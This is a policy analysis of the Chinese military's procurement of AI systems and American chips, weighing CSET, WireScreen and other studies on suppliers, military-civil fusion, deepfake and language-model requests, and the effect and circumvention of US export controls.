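More recent accounts suggest, but do not establish, a move towards greater autonomy. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways*, a notice of an article in The Diplomat, describes PLA-linked research into lethal drone swarms that would fight in cities with minimal human oversight. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the PLA can keep its newspaper's long-standing promise about the role of human commanders.

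### What Chinese specialists thought was missing

The objections to autonomous weapons are partly practical. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to adopting it. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, and people in the defence industry wrote another 16. Many of the writers doubted that AI was reliable or predictable enough for combat, and some warned that it could not tell combatants from civilians. They still mostly favoured developing it, so they may want to delay its use rather than rule it out.

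Data was a major concern. Writers from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military kept some of its records on paper and seldom digitized them. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, and its exercises lack the intensity of real combat, so its AI systems have little realistic data to train on. Others considered Chinese underwater sensors inadequate and noted that long-range data links barely work under water, which seriously handicaps the vehicles that Fedasiuk and colleagues worried about. The PLA also lacked common technical standards and good ways to test AI weapons.

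Bresnick warns that the writers may not have known about the PLA's latest systems or been free to discuss them. The 59 articles were in the sample because they discussed obstacles, so they can't show how common such pessimism was. Bresnick also treated recommendations for future research as signs of present weakness. That is reasonable in a country where open criticism of the military can damage a career, but some of them will have been ordinary research proposals rather than complaints.

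### Requests from 2023 onwards

Many of the 2023 and 2024 requests concerned problems that these writers had described, especially combining data from different sensors. Probasco and colleagues found particularly wide interest in decision support software, which gathers information and suggests what a commander might do. Some units wanted to predict political events from news and social media, and others to find and track military targets. One asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Units also wanted to work out satellites' orbits and what each satellite could do.

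The requests for deepfakes (realistic synthetic images and recordings of people) were unusually explicit. One was for a "fake sample library" built from public video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, with tools for replacing people's faces in videos. Another was for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. Units also sought software to detect deepfakes.

Most of the projects had small budgets, and many were due within three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the projects were experiments and prototypes. They found no requests for major weapons. They suggest that the PLA publishes such candid requests partly to reach commercial firms that have not worked with it before. This would skew the sample towards things a software company can supply quickly.

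Their study can't be compared with the table of uses from 2020. They left out most requests for robots, autonomous vehicles and satellites, planning to cover them separately, and didn't count requests by use because many were vague or served several purposes. That choice was defensible, but it means readers can't check phrases such as "the preponderance of requests" for deepfake systems. Readers also can't look up the documents, which are no longer online and aren't cited individually. It is also unclear whether some requests involved AI. An "algorithm" for tracking satellites, for example, might be ordinary orbital mechanics.

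Awards are better evidence of supply than requests, because a request commits a unit to little, and the unit may cancel the project or find that nobody can deliver it. Requests are more useful for studying ambitions, since they often describe a system in detail, while an award may give only a title.

McFaul and colleagues counted 2,857 AI-related awards for the same two years, less than a third of the number of requests. This difference doesn't show how many requests failed. The requests include early notices of intent, requests for quotations and open tenders, so a single purchase can appear more than once, and the PLA may not publish every award. Probasco and colleagues did not try to trace each request to its outcome, which would be necessary to find out how many succeeded.

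The distinction between requests and purchases matters most for large language models, the technology behind chatbots, because much of the public evidence consists of requests. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) describes requests for models from three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. In August 2025, one unit asked for a DeepSeek model to translate, write documents and analyse flight paths. Another asked for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attack and defence, that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack". Some units also requested American chips.

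McFaul and Bresnick conclude that the PLA "is deploying those models for military use cases", although they acknowledge that their documents don't support comprehensive claims about adoption. The requests they describe show demand for the models, not deployment. Press coverage has also treated demand as evidence of use. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), an article on a report by two US House committees, says that the PLA is "actively using" DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen in cyber training, but the procurement records it mentions show only that the military sought servers able to run them.

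Some use is nonetheless likely. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents from six months of 2025 that called for tools based on DeepSeek, and reported that defence companies had won contracts to develop AI tools for the armed forces. Reuters could not verify all of those tenders (Taipei Times, 2025). Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged that the PLA had "likely procured" generative AI for intelligence work. DeepSeek also publishes models that anyone can download, so a unit with suitable computers could use one without requesting bids or awarding a contract.

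## Who supplied the technology, and the dependence on American chips

Of the 343 AI-related contracts from 2020, 331 named a supplier. Fedasiuk and colleagues counted 273 different suppliers, most of which had won a single contract and none more than four. After checking company websites, job advertisements and ownership records, the researchers classed 166 of the suppliers (61%) as private companies. About a quarter were subsidiaries of state-owned enterprises, and most of the rest were universities or institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

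Most of the private companies had fewer than 50 employees and registered capital of less than $1 million. Typically, science or engineering graduates of an elite university had set up the company in an innovation park, and it relied on contracts from police bureaus, PLA units and state-owned defence enterprises.

By Fedasiuk and colleagues' figures, 108 of the 273 suppliers (40%) were private technology companies founded after 2010. Their summary claims that most of the suppliers fit this description, but that is true only of the private companies, two-thirds of which were founded after 2010. Private companies made up 61% of the suppliers, which Fedasiuk and colleagues misstate as 61% of the AI contracts. They don't give the private share of contracts. It may have been lower, because six of the eleven most active suppliers were universities.

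### American restriction lists

Only 22 of the 273 suppliers (8%) appeared on any of three American lists of restricted Chinese organizations. The Commerce Department's Entity List limits what American firms may sell to listed organizations. The Treasury's list restricts American investment in certain Chinese military companies. The Defense Department's list was originally meant to inform Americans which companies might have military ties, and later executive orders restricted investment in those companies.

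Of the three lists, only the Entity List restricts sales of technology, so the share of suppliers that would have had trouble buying an American component may have been even lower than 8%. However, the 8% leaves out suppliers whose parent company was on a list. Including them raises the share to 16.5% for one of the lists. The United States also refuses by default to license exports of security-related goods to known military users in China, but that rule depends on the exporter knowing who the user is.

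In August 2020, Beijing Zhongtian Yonghua Technology Development, a dealer that was on none of the lists, won a contract to supply "intelligent" sensor equipment to CASC, the state aerospace company, which the Defense Department had designated a Chinese military company. A business directory describes the dealer as mainly a seller of imported instruments, including those of the American companies Agilent and Fluke and the Japanese company Hioki. The contract is good evidence that CASC could buy foreign goods through such a dealer, but it doesn't show who made the sensors, so it doesn't prove that CASC bought American goods this way.

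### Whether military-civil fusion worked

Fedasiuk and colleagues took the number of private suppliers as a sign that MCF was speeding up the PLA's access to AI. Some of the companies call themselves "military-civil fusion enterprises". But the study has no earlier count to compare with 2020. Private companies also make much of China's commercial software and drones, so an army buying these products off the shelf would have had many private suppliers under almost any policy.

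McFaul and colleagues could test the policy better because they studied more contracts, from 2023 and 2024, and broke down the money by type of supplier. They focused on the 338 organizations that had won at least two AI-related contracts. Of these, 243 (72%) were nontraditional vendors, meaning companies that don't report state ownership. These vendors won 764 contracts, more than either research institutions or state-owned enterprises, though the state-owned enterprises won most of the money.

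| Type of supplier | Value of priced contracts | Share of that value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | $242.9 million | 63% | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | $100.8 million | 26% | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | $43.4 million | 11% | $161,438 |

Research institutes inside the state companies won $132.9 million, more than all 243 nontraditional vendors combined. Eleven of the fifteen suppliers with the most contracts were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with close ties to the defence sector. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned maker of military electronics, won 90 contracts, while the most successful nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20.

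It is tempting to compare the 61% of 2020 with the 72% of the later study and conclude that private companies were gaining ground. The later study, however, credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent companies, while the earlier one counted about 67 state subsidiaries as separate suppliers. If those 67 had belonged to, say, ten parent groups, the private share in 2020 would have been:

166 ÷ (273 − 67 + 10) ≈ 77%

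The whole increase could therefore come from the change in counting. The later study also left out suppliers that had won only once, and its category of nontraditional vendors is loose. iFlytek Digital, for example, used to belong to iFlytek, a speech recognition company that has been on the Entity List since 2019. The parent reportedly sold its shares in 2021 to a group whose ultimate beneficiaries were iFlytek executives.

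McFaul and colleagues found some evidence of competition. Nontraditional vendors won 61% of the contracts they bid for, about the same as research institutions (61%) and state-owned enterprises (63%), which challenges the idea that state companies face few serious rivals. But the notices listed only the three most competitive bids, and the study calculated these rates only for organizations that had won at least twice. The rates therefore exclude companies that bid repeatedly and always lost, as well as companies that never managed to bid, whose experience would reveal the barriers MCF was meant to remove.

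Sceptics in 2021 based their case on those barriers. Yoram Evron, a contributor to the roundtable by Bitzinger and colleagues, argued that MCF had not significantly improved military procurement. Legal and bureaucratic hurdles remained, and the government had not created the conditions for civilian companies to take part on a large scale. Zi Yang, another contributor, blamed secrecy. The state had opened up a little to attract private companies, but its secrecy rules still deterred some, and it usually put security first when openness and security conflicted.

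The contract data from 2023 and 2024 are consistent with this account, despite the long list of private suppliers. Many civilian companies can sell to the PLA, but mostly in small amounts, and the state conglomerates are still the only ones that can assemble advanced weapons. McFaul and colleagues think China may have had some success in bringing competition to its defence sector, but say it is unclear whether MCF was responsible. Finding out would require comparing similar companies before and after particular reforms, or asking suppliers why they started bidding.

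### Ninety-seven chips

Evron thought MCF's most immediate effect was to bring advanced foreign know-how into high-priority weapons. For AI, the most important foreign technology was the AI chip, a processor suited to training or running machine learning systems. *Harnessed Lightning* described the PLA as wholly dependent on AI chips designed by American companies and made in Taiwan and South Korea. It cited researchers at China's industry ministry, who estimated that the country imported more than 90% of its high-end chips. That estimate covers the whole economy, so it is weak evidence about the PLA in particular.

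In June 2022, CSET's follow-up study, *Silicon Twist*, searched the same 2020 purchase records for chips. *Harnessed Lightning* had mentioned "myriad" contracts for American-designed chips, but *Silicon Twist* identified 24 contracts, for a total of 97 chips. Nearly all the chips were designed by the American companies Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel or Microsemi. CSET also looked for high-end AI chips from Chinese designers, including Sugon, Phytium and Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon, and reported finding no public orders for any.

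The 97 chips show that PLA units and defence companies could order American designs through ordinary dealers, but they are weaker evidence of dependence. *beware an embargo on ai chips to china says report*, in the trade publication eeNews Europe, pointed out that secret purchases might show a different balance. Chinese chips could also have reached the PLA inside complete computers, whose purchase notices need not name the processor. Some of the 97 may have had nothing to do with AI, because the study counted field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure, which are also common in radar and radio equipment.

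The study found that the 97 chips came from seven Chinese vendors, none of which was on an American list of restricted buyers. Probably none of the chips needed an export licence from the United States or any other government, so the sales did not show a failure to enforce the rules.

The study compared blacklisting the seven vendors to playing "whack-a-mole". Chips are small and hard to track, and if Washington blocked one dealer, the PLA could turn to another. The PLA also buys finished AI systems from universities and private companies that use American chips. To stop that trade by blacklisting buyers, Washington would have to restrict much of China's civilian technology sector.

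The study also opposed a complete embargo on AI chips. It argued that an embargo would alienate Taiwan, South Korea and other partners, and threaten the long-term health of the American chip industry, which depends on foreign sales. *Harnessed Lightning* had also objected that cutting off the PLA could help China's own chipmakers.

*Silicon Twist* proposed controls based on the physical and technical features of a chip, whoever was buying it. Ryan Fedasiuk, the lead author, told the technology news site FedScoop that such controls would give the Commerce Department "much more latitude to act at its own initiative". The department would not need to prove that a particular dealer served the PLA. According to the study, the controls would work only if allies joined in, particularly Taiwan and South Korea, which made most of the chips.

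The proposed controls on chip features would become an embargo if the government set the limit low and refused every licence. If it set the limit high, the PLA could keep buying chips that are good enough for many military uses. The study acknowledged the uncertainty and left open whether the United States should try to manage the PLA's access to chips at all.

### The rules of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration introduced controls that also relied on a chip's features. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, explains that a chip needed a licence if it met two conditions:

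- it could perform at least 300 trillion operations per second
- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more

The second condition was meant to cover chips that work together in large data centres, but not those for games consoles and other single machines. The rules applied to every buyer in China, including American companies with data centres there, and officials told sellers to expect a refusal. They also covered foreign chips made with American technology, so Washington could restrict manufacturers abroad without first getting their governments' agreement.

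The rules shared *Silicon Twist*'s basic idea but came closer to an embargo on the best chips and relied less on allies. The resemblance does not prove that the study influenced them. CSIS attributes the change to the failure of earlier, narrower controls. In 2015 the Obama administration blocked sales of Intel's Xeon processors to military supercomputing centres such as the one at NUDT. Direct sales stopped, but shell companies kept buying the chips, and NUDT went on to build leading supercomputers with them.

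Few of the 97 chips from 2020 are likely to have met both conditions. Nvidia's A100, one of the main chips the rules affected, only went on sale that year. The rules therefore targeted future large-scale computing and would have left much of the trade described in *Silicon Twist* unaffected.

The rules also had a loophole, because they did not cover a chip that fell below either threshold. Nvidia kept the processing power of its A100 and H100 chips high but reduced their connection speeds to 400 and 300 gigabytes per second, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. It sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. Washington restricted both in 2023. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Rules based on a chip's features save officials from having to pursue individual dealers,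 but officials must update them as companies redesign their chips.

### Requests and purchases since the controls

McFaul and Bresnick found that PLA units continued to request advanced American computing hardware, with hundreds of requests between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen export-controlled Nvidia H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics using Chinese language models. In July, another request was for a server with H20s, a less powerful Nvidia chip designed for China, to simulate a "demonstration and verification system". A third buyer, in 2024, wanted 10 million hours of supercomputer processing from a supplier that could provide older Nvidia chips, the V100 or A100.

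McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot assess from these requests how widely the PLA uses American chips. Many of the documents also required domestic technology, in keeping with Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency.

WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, published a larger count in *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, of which over 540 named a chip model. The A100 appeared in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. WireScreen traced 374 supplier companies, from large listed firms to shell companies with one employee. One supplier switched from food trading to selling graphics processors and changed its name on the same day.

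WireScreen's counts don't fully support its title. The records include failed tenders, so an entry for the A100 isn't necessarily a purchase, and some of the 177 entries may date from before the chip's ban in October 2022. WireScreen also has a commercial interest in making its data look valuable. Its individual cases are more persuasive. NUDT, which has been on the Entity List since 2015, awarded a contract worth about $55 million for a computing cluster to Digital China, a technology distributor. That award exceeded the $49 million total for all 205 priced AI contracts in *Harnessed Lightning*.

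Some military buyers asked for Nvidia processors inside servers from approved Chinese brands such as Sugon and Inspur. These orders look like purchases of domestic equipment, so a requirement to buy domestic technology is weaker evidence that the military is using Chinese chips, and a search for chip names will miss some American ones. Another military buyer awarded about $2.8 million for time on a commercial company's processors instead of buying its own. When a military user sends its calculations to a data centre in China, there is no shipment for customs officers to intercept.

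The controls still made chips harder to get, though they did not end access. WireScreen found supplier shortages and failed tenders, and its author, John Costello, concluded that the controls had raised the cost of buying chips at every stage.

In response, Nvidia spokesperson John Rizzo told the New York Times that advanced AI systems usually use at least a hundred thousand chips, far more than the procurement records showed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*. That is a good reason to doubt that the PLA is training leading AI models on chips it has bought itself, but the chips can still matter for work that needs far fewer of them. One cyber unit wanted A100-class servers to run a password-cracking program, and the laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s planned to use models that Chinese companies had already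 trained.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk. That risk may well explain why Beijing wants domestic replacements, but the requests show that some units were prepared to accept it. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, adds that China does not yet make enough good chips to meet its needs. Bresnick sees no sign that American companies supply the PLA directly and thinks independent distributors probably supply it. Bresnick favours stricter controls but concedes that many uses of computer vision don't need advanced chips, so controls could delay only part of the PLA's work on AI.

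The Trump administration loosened the controls in December 2025 by opening a route for licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. The chips must pass through an American testing laboratory, which allows the government to collect a 25% tariff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the policy would let Chinese organizations buy just under a million H200s, and expresses doubt that American officials could check who uses the chips once they are in China. An order for sixteen chips would be very hard to spot among a million. The Chinese government also had reservations and had not approved the imports by June 2026.

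Senators questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang about the illegal trade at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang and the administration of being willing to let the Chinese military use American AI technology (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Huang said smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips to China.

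Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is also investigating, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Huang's admission concerned smuggling into China in general, and Chinese AI companies probably want far more of these chips than the PLA does. But once the chips are in the country, a distributor can sell a few to a military laboratory, much as Zhongtian Yonghua could sell imported instruments to CASC, and Nvidia may never find out.
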